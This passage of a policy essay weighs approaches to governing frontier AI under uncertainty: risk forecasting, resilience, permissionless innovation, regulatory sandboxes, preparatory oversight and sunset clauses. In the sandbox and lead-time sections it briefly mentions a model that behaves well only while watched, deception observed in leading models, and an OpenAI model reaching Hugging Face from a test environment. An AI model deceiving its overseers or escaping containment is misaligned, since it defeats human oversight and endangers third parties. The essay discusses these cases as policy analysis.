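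Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to answer forecasters who have no method but can point to a good record. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports it too, but gives 1% for anything less likely than that, which makes a one-in-a-million event seem ten thousand times too likely. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the second forecaster errs on only one question in a hundred. The logarithmic score grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The error lowers this score by about 0.0025 points on the affected questions, or 0.000025 points averaged over all questions, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. Detecting so small a gap would take roughly (0.3 / 0.000025)² questions, or more than a hundred million. With the Brier score, which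 penalises the squared error, it would take about a trillion.

These totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, the same luck affects both, and about a thousand questions would usually be enough to tell them apart when every event has a true chance below 1%. So skill at judging rare events can be measured in principle. But nobody has a thousand settled questions about AI disasters, and forecasters with a good record on floods or coups might not be as good at predicting AI disasters.

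Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published odds are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also pushes estimates up. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover, so anyone unsure of a small probability does best to round it up. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why the odds might be too low, arguing that advocates of restriction rely on high odds and must defend them. That is fair in an argument about which side must justify its position, but it makes the essay a poor guide to the size of the risk.

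Later evidence also weakens their advice to prefer superforecasters to AI experts when readers must trust somebody's odds. They gave this advice because trained generalists usually forecast better than specialists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had. Todd's scores cover AI abilities and don't test the extinction odds, but they remove a reason for leaning towards the superforecasters' lower odds.

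### Reasons that citizens can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is about legitimacy, and better forecasts would only partly answer it. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. A ban on open models, whose files anybody can download and modify, would take something valuable from the companies and researchers who use them. A forecaster's hunch would not justify that loss to them, and expressing the hunch as a percentage, such as the 15% chance of doom given by Lina Khan when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, can hide how little evidence lies behind it.

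Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the point in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, using California's SB 1047 as evidence. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the others objected mainly that the government was exceeding its authority based on premises these opponents did not share.

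The principle protects the people a rule would restrict more than the people who would be in danger without it, and who can reasonably reject the belief that the danger is small. Hugging Face, for instance, had not agreed to the risk of an attack by OpenAI's system. A rule on how companies contain their models can now be based on an event that anybody can examine. The legitimacy objection is much weaker against such a rule than against a permanent ban on superintelligence, which is still based on a forecast.

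### Estimates that officials cannot avoid

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials make estimates whether they want to or not. Calling a risk "negligible" is a vague estimate, and a government that prepares for pandemics but not alien invasions has ranked the two risks. Numerical forecasts also let everyone see when forecasters change their estimates. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus raised their estimate of the chance of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still ruling it out.

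Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this. The question about Ukraine had a clear answer within months, and forecasters could compare their records on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones for the same reason, but forecasters get no such feedback on extinction. Still, an official who rejects both the 3% and 0.38% estimates has to decide how many people to hire to test models, and that decision implies some view of the danger. The public can challenge a rough range more easily if officials state it openly.

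A harder objection is that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor ended the 2024 essay by saying that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is unclear how they know whether a restriction would raise or lower it.

Their best answer is that the direction of an effect can be easier to judge than its size. A doctor who has no idea of a patient's chance of a heart attack still knows that smoking raises it. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that licences and limits on open models would leave only a few suppliers, so one flaw would affect every product built on the same model, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would also have the access they need to find faults. Both effects are plausible, but others work in the opposite direction.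 Fewer copies of a dangerous model mean fewer people who can misuse it, and a single supplier can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Researchers have measured the net effect of smoking but not of AI licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the 2025 essay that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size.

So the objection defeats their claim that restriction raises the risk. It doesn't touch the claim that whoever restricts people owes them a reason.

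### Resilience in place of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor propose an alternative, resilience, which means preparing society to absorb a shock and recover from it. Following Marchant and Stevens, they think it is too difficult with AI to identify dangers before release, as risk analysis and precaution require. Liability works better but runs into disputes over what caused a harm. Governments can build resilience without knowing exactly which shock is coming.

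Most of their measures would help however AI develops. These include technical staff in government, mandatory accident reports, protection for whistleblowers and research on how criminals actually use AI. They also propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would hinder biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI. To defend against hackers, they propose paying people to find flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, as technology companies already do for their own products.

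*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, relies on the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders made better use of these tools than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet went through a bad period, when fifteen-year-olds could knock large shopping sites offline, and they do not expect the change to AI to be smooth either.

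They worry that restriction would keep growing. They estimate that limiting the best models gives a government a few months before similar abilities become widely available. For a longer delay, it would have to control open models too, and then online access to capable ones. They point to American attempts to control encryption software, which included export restrictions and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example supports their point about the drawbacks of restriction, but it also shows a government correcting a restriction, as advocates of early action say governments can.

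The 2026 essay offers a test for proposed laws. An intervention is "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The SAFE AI Act would have the first two, since it would block dangerous models before anybody misused them, but not the third, because Congress would pass it through the normal process. The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026 arguably had all three.

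Resilience has its own difficulties. Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments to prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They also recommend open models, so that defenders everywhere have good AI, while conceding that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, but that readiness helps little with open models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

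They also acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the American federal government is poor at all of this. That weakens their own case, because they doubt that officials can run a licensing system but ask the same officials to do something that takes more coordination. If a government holds back and then fails to build the defences, it has accepted the risk without reducing it.

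Rapid progress has changed the emphasis of Narayanan and Kapoor's work more than its conclusion. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the "normal technology" framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. Four months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They think people and organisations will change more slowly than the models, which gives society time to adapt.

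The new organisation will test regularly for recursive self-improvement. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks with answers anybody can check, but they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work like research. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that almost no evidence could change anybody's view of extinction risk. They have now named a development that would change their own framework, and they are trying to measure how close it is. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their belief that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. If it spreads fast, defences that depend on ordinary policymaking may come too late.

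### Permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer reaches a similar position without relying on any particular theory of AI. He defends permissionless innovation, under which people may try out new technologies by default and the law deals with harm afterwards. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he borrows Thomas Aquinas's image of a captain who could keep his ship safe forever by never leaving port.

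Thierer's main argument is that engineers improve their products by finding out how they fail, so a rule that prevents the failures also prevents the improvements. He adds that rules made in advance restrain products that would have done no harm and miss harms that nobody anticipated. These mistakes tend to last, and he cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated.

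He expects lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law to handle most of what goes wrong. He accepts precaution where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and his examples are autonomous weapons and perhaps some police profiling. But he wants critics to prove the danger by risk analysis first, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do that for a new kind of catastrophe. His exception would therefore cover weapons, whose purpose is obvious, but almost never an AI system that turned out to be dangerous in an unexpected way.

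Thierer's approach suits harms that a court can repair. If software wrongly refuses somebody a loan, a judge can order compensation and the lender can correct the software. Thierer wrote before ChatGPT appeared, and he was right that the vast majority of AI products are nothing like a hand grenade. But the bills now before Congress concern the few models that might be as dangerous as one.

### Tentative rules

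Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich are just as doubtful that anybody knows what to regulate, but they argue against waiting. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, a February 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, they recall that officials in the early days of steam trains feared passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. Lawmakers could make the same kind of mistake with AI. Even so, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare waiting for clearer knowledge to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up, because a government that does nothing still shapes what happens.

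Some proponents of adaptive regulation argue that governments need not choose between a bad rule now and no rule, because they can change their rules later. They think the goals and tools of AI regulation should both be tentative, and that agencies should gather evidence and adjust a rule for as long as it is in force. They concede that governments rarely do this, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. Their argument supports regulating on the condition that agencies keep revising their rules, more than it supports restraint. It also leaves open how an agency can learn about a product that existing rules keep off the market. Many governments have responded to this problem with regulatory sandboxes.

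### How a sandbox works

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016, for financial technology, and more than 70 jurisdictions have since adopted the model, according to *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026). Firms usually go through the same stages, though details vary. Suppose a company has built software that sets doses of a blood-thinning drug, but the rules require a doctor to set every dose.

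Companies apply to join a sandbox, and the regulator chooses among them. The British authority looked for firms that had a real innovation, would benefit consumers, were ready to test and genuinely needed the sandbox. Article 58 of the EU's AI Act gives applicants a decision within three months and lets small firms take part free of charge.

The company and the regulator then agree on a plan. It might cover 2,000 patients in four hospitals for six months, with a nurse checking each dose, and it would define the errors that end the trial. In return, the regulator relaxes the rule about doctors for those patients during the trial. In some sandboxes the regulator changes or suspends a rule, while in others it leaves the law as it is and promises not to punish an honest mistake.

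During the trial the company reports its results, and the regulator can demand new safeguards or stop the test. At the end the company may apply for full approval, change the software or drop it. Under Article 57 the authority writes an exit report on the results and lessons, and the company can use this report as evidence that it complies with the Act.

The regulator learns how often the software errs and whether nurses catch the errors. It may also find that the rule about doctors protected nobody, or that it prevented a kind of mistake the company had not considered. One trial seldom justifies changing a law, though. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out that the evidence has to pass from companies through national authorities to the European Commission, which can adjust the rules, and that the Act lacks a clear technical basis for this. They want a common technical test environment to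 work alongside the legal supervision and produce comparable data, because results cannot be combined if each company measures accuracy or bias in its own way.

### Sandboxes for AI in Europe and America

The AI Act is the first European law to require each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) reports that amendments have moved the deadline for setting them up to 2 August 2027. A company in a sandbox that follows its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

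Companies may also fear, as Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe, that a sandbox will not shield them from penalties under other laws. Penalties under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, for example, would matter a great deal to the company with the dosing software. Article 57 extends the protection to other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws helped to supervise the trial. Companies also have few successful examples to reassure them.

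The British government has proposed a bolder sandbox that would cover the whole economy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) describes targeted changes to the rules, with safeguards and monitoring, for AI products "that current regulation hinders". The department gathered evidence until January 2026. The law firm Wiggin notes that ministers could make some of the temporary changes permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament scrutinises less than a full act. RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* adds that either the government or individual regulators might run the sandbox.

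The Lab needs an act of Parliament, as a member of the House of Lords said in a March 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*. The minister replied that legislation was on the way. According to a written answer to the UK Parliament, the King's Speech has since confirmed that the government intends to introduce a Regulating for Growth Bill. Howard Kennedy's *The UK's AI Growth Lab* expects the government to start with sectors such as legal services, and says the real test will be whether firms are willing to take part.

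US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. As introduced, it would let AI companies ask the White House's science and technology office for two-year waivers from federal rules, which renewals could extend to ten years. Ten years is longer than most AI companies have existed, so a fully renewed waiver would be close to a permanent exemption.

A Utah law that took effect in 2024 set up a state AI office that studies chosen subjects and can sign agreements that soften state rules or penalties for a company while it tests a product. The office's first subject was mental health, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies do with users' data. The study ended in new restrictions, which is a useful answer to critics who regard sandboxes as a form of deregulation.

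| Scheme | What a participant gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 57 | Supervision, and no fines under the AI Act for good-faith mistakes | Every member state must have one by 2 August 2027 |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Temporary changes to the rules in chosen sectors | The government has announced legislation |
| US SANDBOX Act | Waivers from federal rules for two to ten years | Senate bill, introduced September 2025 |
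| Utah | An agreement that softens state rules or penalties | Operating since 2024 |

### What the British results measure

The best-known measurements of a sandbox's effects come from Britain's original financial sandbox. In research for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues compared firms' fundraising before and after entry with that of firms that did not enter. Entry was associated with a 15% increase in capital raised and a 50% increase in the probability of raising any capital. The gains were larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. A regulator's acceptance seems to reassure investors about a firm they can't easily judge, and it also removes some doubt about whether the product will be legal.

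Selection may account for part of the result. The authority accepted 50 of the 146 applications to its first two rounds, and it was looking for promising firms, which investors might have backed anyway. Comparing firms over time removes constant differences between them, but a firm may apply just when its prospects are improving.

Even if the sandbox caused the whole increase, the study measures money, not whether the firms' customers lost less to fraud or bad advice than other people did, or whether the authority wrote better rules afterwards. Those are the results that matter to the argument about ignorance, because sandboxes are meant to replace guesses about harm with knowledge. Investors might even become more confident because the rules had become weaker. The evidence therefore supports sandboxes as a way to help young firms, but their value for learning about danger remains largely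 unmeasured.

### Which harms a trial can reveal

A sandbox requires less foresight than a licence in one respect, because the regulator need not decide in advance whether the product is safe enough for everybody. But it assumes that harm will appear during a small, short trial. This assumption fits the blood-thinning software fairly well, since a wrong dose causes bleeding within days, the hospital records it, and a nurse can stop the next wrong dose. However, a trial of 2,000 patients will usually miss an error that affects one patient in 10,000, and six months is too short to find out whether nurses lose the skill of spotting a bad dose once they trust the machine.

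Some harms appear only when nearly everybody uses a product. A trial with one lender may detect that its software favours certain neighbourhoods, but it cannot show what happens when all lenders buy the same software and a wrongly rejected applicant has nowhere else to go.

Frontier models are the worst fit for regulatory sandboxes. A model that behaves well only while people are watching would pass a supervised trial, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, though they regard it as an engineering problem. The trial must also be safe to run. A sandbox limits harm by limiting the number of users, which doesn't help if the system can get out and act elsewhere. OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face from a test environment that had no customers.

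Even in modest cases, a trial can miss harms that take years to appear. Legal services are a likely starting point for the British Lab, and they have the advantage that clients are easy to identify and insurers can compensate them for mistakes. A client will know within weeks if the software misreads a parking dispute, but a defective will may go unnoticed until the client dies, perhaps thirty years after the regulator has reported the trial as a success.

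## The case for keeping options open, and sunset clauses

A government that can predict neither the dangers of AI nor the effects of its own rules could leave developers mostly free for now and use the time to learn how to regulate them. Winter and Bullock, who both work at LawAI, make the fullest case for this in their essay of April 2026. They want to preserve option value, which is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. They make four assumptions:

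1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what good or harm it will bring, or how best to manage it.
3. A technology with that much effect, and with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments will take years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

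Uncertainty is their reason for putting off detailed rules, and the slow pace of building institutions is their reason for starting to prepare immediately.

### Why they reject both the free market and precaution

Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for permissionless innovation. They believe that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept cheap, clean electricity off the market, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. But they argue that people who want the government to stay out of AI usually assume that AI will remain an ordinary technology. They point out that hardly anybody would defend a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI became as important to armies as nuclear fission, governments would step in, and officials with no experience of AI might write rules that hurt the industry without protecting anybody. AI companies therefore also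 benefit from competent regulators.

Winter and Bullock reject the strong precautionary principle because it would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future and doesn't account for the harm that regulation can do. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as the end of all life, outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but object that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research, and that restriction could prevent the development of an AI that would have averted a nuclear war or a pandemic. Both objections also apply to maximin.

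They then fall back on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, which they admit is almost as rough as the precautionary rule. This is the weakest step in the essay, because transformative AI would by definition be unlike almost every earlier technology, and no society could have recorded its own destruction by a technology.

They also object to rules based on predictions, because governments are bad at predicting technology and find it hard to abandon rules. The International Energy Agency, for example, spent more than a decade forecasting that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. If officials underestimate AI in the same way, that is another reason to prepare early.

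Their last argument, made in April, was that a treaty banning frontier AI development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so even people who want one should support preparation in the meantime. They also noted that Congress was not taking the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill seriously. By December, three bills that would let the government block dangerous models were under discussion. Preparation measures are probably still easier to pass than licensing, but by a smaller margin than in April.

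### What governments would build now

Most of the measures give governments information. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency rules, which make companies publish documents, from reporting rules, which make companies send more sensitive details to an agency. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule under which about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock want a federal replacement, since states generally cannot store or use such information securely. Auditors would then check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

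Employees may know things that their company leaves out of its reports. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. Winter and Bullock support Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who tell the government about a specific danger to the public even when nobody has broken a law. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company that released a similar model without warning would probably not have broken any law.

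An agency also needs people who understand what it receives. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, a permanent legal basis and more money. The British counterpart has about ten times as much funding. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, and they want security standards for AI laboratories because a government cannot control a model that a foreign state has already stolen.

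Winter and Bullock propose flexible definitions because a number written into law can become outdated. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the California legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the figure would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define a frontier model and update the definition. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 did something similar, and legislators probably added the cost figure to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. A definition that an agency can update gives companies less certainty, and people may object to unelected officials deciding who has to obey the law.

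### The forecasts behind the plan

Winter and Bullock concede that they are making predictions too, but their prediction about transformative AI is modest and does not require a date or even a high probability. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extends the period to about 15 years and says even a small chance is enough. If progress stalled, the preparations would be mostly redundant and taxpayers would have lost some money.

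The claim that institutions take years to build is more doubtful. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, was testing frontier models within a year of opening in November 2023, so a willing government can hire experts quickly. But the institute relied on companies to cooperate, and governments may need much longer to pass the laws for a mandatory system.

The essay's case for almost unlimited spending, of political capital as well as money, is that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth its cost a thousand times over. For that to be true of a $1 billion programme, success would have to be worth $20 trillion. That is conceivable if the programme prevented a catastrophe, but not if it only made a regulator slightly better informed. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the same kind of calculation when forecasters use it to justify restrictions. The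 calculation is more acceptable here because taxpayers would share the cost and nobody would lose the freedom to build or use a model. But political capital is limited, and a government that uses it all on preparation will have none left for an urgent safety rule.

The plan also depends on officials recognising when preparation is no longer enough. Winter and Bullock say that governments should act if it becomes clear that regulation is needed to prevent an intolerable risk, but they do not say which test result or incident would make it clear. A reader of Bullock's article replied that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem. Experts who look at the same data often disagree about danger, so a government that waits for clarity may wait a long time. Trigger-based rules try to settle in advance when a government should act.

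### Abuse, neglect and delay

A government with more power to regulate AI may use it badly. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, Winter and Bullock think the government abused powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they recognise that officials might need those powers in a real emergency. They would leave expanded emergency powers out of the plan and prefer measures that officials can't easily turn against citizens, such as model testing. They would also forbid officials to use AI systems that fail tests for refusing illegal orders.

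For everything else they rely on oversight by elected politicians, including the White House, which offers little protection when the White House is the source of the abuse. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the federal government's work on privacy and AI. The reader expected the commission to find it harder to build an expert staff.

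Without emergency powers, the government may find a danger that it has no authority to stop. Congress would then have to pass a law, and Winter and Bullock themselves note that it enacted only 27 bills in 2023. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but they covered only foreign nationals, so officials cannot count on them. Congress could give an agency a narrow power to pause a model, subject to quick court review. This would somewhat increase the risk of abuse, but it would let the government act in a crisis without waiting for a new law.

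Agencies may also leave their powers unused. In *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Matthew Wansley asks why American agencies had not regulated fracking, e-cigarettes or self-driving cars. He argues that agencies must gather a lot of information before they can justify a rule, so they delay while the industry grows. By the time they have the evidence, the companies are politically strong enough to resist. The reporting and testing that Winter and Bullock propose would help agencies collect evidence sooner, but would not reduce the considerable influence that the leading AI companies already have.

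Supporters of early action also object that a prepared government may still act too late. Preparation reduces lead time, the time between deciding that a safeguard is needed and having it in force. Suppose testers discover a dangerous ability in March 2028. If the government started from nothing and needed 18 months, the delay in the SAFE AI Act, its safeguards would begin in September 2029. A prepared government might have them in force by June 2028, 15 months earlier, but that would still be too late if somebody exploited the ability in April. A shorter lead time also would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test.

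Winter and Bullock accept that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing, so they disagree with the early-action side mostly about how much warning governments will get. Preferring preparation is reasonable for people who expect months or years of visible danger, but not for those who expect a disaster with little warning, unless some limits are already in force.

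### Extreme outcomes need separate advice

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, the George Washington University paper of September 2026, treats catastrophe as a separate problem. It identifies four features of emerging technologies that affect how governments should regulate them:

- Regulators have little information at first.
- The technology keeps changing.
- It may bring extreme harms or extreme benefits.
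- People may react to a rule by evading it or by turning against it.

Adaptive regulation, the paper's default, deals with the first two features. An agency that sets a poor standard for the accuracy of medical software can see the errors and correct the standard.

This method fails for extreme harms because there may be no chance to correct the first error. The paper therefore advises regulators to specify the extreme outcomes that worry them and to use scenario planning, in which officials work through detailed accounts of possible futures. The advice is sensible, but as Carpenter and colleagues pointed out, nobody can list all the large harms. Scenarios are most useful for dangers that somebody has already imagined, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

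The paper calls risks "reactive" when they change in response to regulation, for example if developers train models just under a computing threshold. For this reason, it recommends that regulators also prepare society to cope with the harms that regulation fails to prevent, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience.

### How a sunset clause works

Periodic reviews are easy to skip. A sunset clause gives legislators a reason to do them, because the rule expires if they do nothing. Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar who has written widely on temporary laws, recommends sunset clauses for disruptive products in *The Innovation State* (2015), because such products change so fast that rules for them soon become obsolete.

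Suppose that in 2027 Congress requires safety tests for frontier models and sets the rule to expire at the end of 2030. In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, Ranchordás advises legislators to consider how fast the industry changes and how long they will need to collect meaningful results when choosing the date. An American tax credit for wind power shows the problem with too short a period. Congress renewed it for three years at a time, but a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop, so investors could not count on having the credit when they finished.

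Somebody must then evaluate the rule before it expires. In American states that use sunsets for agencies and licensing boards, auditors or legislative staff usually do this. They interview board members and people in the regulated profession, and examine complaints and accounts. The reviewers can recommend keeping the board as it is, changing it, merging it with another or abolishing it (Baugus and Bose 2015, *Sunset Legislation in the States*). Ranchordás wants reviewers to publish their criteria in advance and legislators to explain why if they ignore the findings. In 1975, a federal court criticised the Federal Power Commission for repeatedly extending an experimental programme without a meaningful review.

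Ranchordás also recommends applying an experimental rule to only some people or places, so evaluators can compare them with the rest. In 2015 Portland let Uber and Lyft operate under trial rules for four months, then extended the trial. After six months it had recommendations for permanent rules, including one on wheelchair access.

The last step is a vote, and a sunset clause means that the testing rule's supporters, rather than its opponents, need a majority in both chambers. Suppose that by 2030 the House of Representatives wants to keep the rule and the Senate wants to end it. A permanent rule would survive because repeal needs both chambers, but a rule with a sunset clause would expire because renewal needs both too. Elbridge Gerry made this point in the first Congress, when he warned that a president or a single chamber could block the repeal of a permanent law.

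The law professor Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that opponents of a three-year law have little reason to fight for early repeal, since they can wait and block its renewal. By contrast, he says, a ten-year law ends so far in the future that companies and campaigners at first behave as if it were permanent. He thinks temporary laws are especially useful against newly recognised risks, when the first judgement is likely to be wrong.

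### Whether lawmakers reconsider or simply renew

Sunset laws became popular in American states after Colorado passed one in 1976. Legislators hoped to get rid of obsolete agencies, but Ranchordás reports that they repeatedly renewed most agencies. Baugus and Bose counted 505 more recent reviews in 11 states. The states ended 104 (21%) of the boards and laws under review and renewed the rest. Ohio accounts for much of the total because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share ended falls to about 11%.

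Renewal can still follow real reconsideration. Baugus and Bose also looked at 15 reports, which they call a suggestive sample. Seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five to renewal without them, two to a board's abolition and one to a postponed decision. Maryland, for instance, found that it had too few hair-removal specialists to justify a separate licensing board, so it moved their regulation to a committee under the nursing board.

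Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that temporary laws grew from 3.49% of legislation in the first Israeli parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws he studied did expire, contrary to the common belief that legislators always renew them. But a law can expire without anyone having studied whether it worked, and he also found that the evidence challenges the link between temporary laws and better regulation.

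The US Congress has renewed some expiring laws and let others lapse. In 2006, after an intense debate, it renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the counter-terrorism law it passed after the attacks of September 2001. In 2004 it let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse. Renewal can also depend on issues unrelated to the law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped to hold up the act's long-term renewal.

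Kysar (2011), a critic of temporary legislation, argues that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Supporters reply that the results depend on how sunsets are designed. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises research by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, who used about 60 years of state data and found that states' income per person rose by about 27% within ten years of adopting sunsets. That rise is far too large to attribute to reviews of state agencies, and the estimate shrinks when Jones and Quandt exclude states without a good match for comparison. Their more believable finding is that the gains come early, when reviewers clear a backlog of weak programmes, and fade once agencies learn how to survive a review. They recommend requiring an active vote for renewal and investing in measuring results.

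Together, these studies show that an expiry date forces a decision without ensuring that it is informed. A testing rule for AI would probably survive if an agency and an industry of private testers had grown up around it. It could also lapse because of an unrelated dispute, even if the tests were working well.

### Expiry dates on bans of state AI laws

An expiry date can also limit a ban on rules, and Congress has considered two such bans for AI. A moratorium in a June 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. Its sponsors later shortened it to five years, exempted some general laws and applied it only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

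Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because it would have reduced the government's options. Congress passes few laws, so it probably would not have reversed the ban or replaced the state rules with federal ones. They say Congress had never overridden nearly all state laws on a technology without first passing a federal law on it. They accept that federal rules should eventually replace some state rules, but they want Congress to decide on the federal approach first and then override only the state laws that conflict with it.

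The discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 came closer to this. Roll Call reports that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, leaving laws on the use of AI in place. California would have lost its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. The draft would also have brought frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal control. It would have imposed federal duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

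Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would instead leave stronger state laws in force.

| Provision | What the expiry date limits | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban, 1994 | A restriction, for ten years | The restriction ends, as it did in 2004 |
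| First version of the AI moratorium, 2025 | A ban on enforcing state AI laws, for ten years | States can enforce their AI laws again |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | A ban on state laws about AI development, for three years | States can regulate development again |
| SANDBOX Act, 2025 | A company's exemption from a federal rule, for two years at a time | The rule applies to the company again |

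People who want rules can offer a sunset to reassure companies that a bad restriction won't last, and people who want fewer rules can offer one to reassure states that they will get their powers back. By Gersen's reasoning, the ten-year moratorium would have worked almost like a permanent one in its early years, whereas a three-year ban would have forced companies to prepare for another vote soon. Companies would have had to win that vote to keep a single national standard, while states would only have had to block it.

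Even a three-year ban on state rules for AI development could do lasting damage if AI changes quickly. A ban starting in January 2027 would cover most of the period in which some laboratory leaders expect AI to match people at most economically valuable work. It would also stop states from trying different rules, so Congress would have less evidence in 2030 for deciding whether to renew it.

### Choosing the date

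Whoever writes a sunset clause for an AI rule has to forecast when people will know more, but not what they will learn. If the date is too early, reviewers will have little evidence, and if it is too late, the rule may be out of date for years. Leading AI benchmarks, for example, often stop being useful within two years.

Lawmakers also have to use what they learn. The European Union builds reviews into many of its technology laws, but a review can take place without leading to corrections. For emergency laws, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* identifies the review as central to whether a sunset clause is effective.

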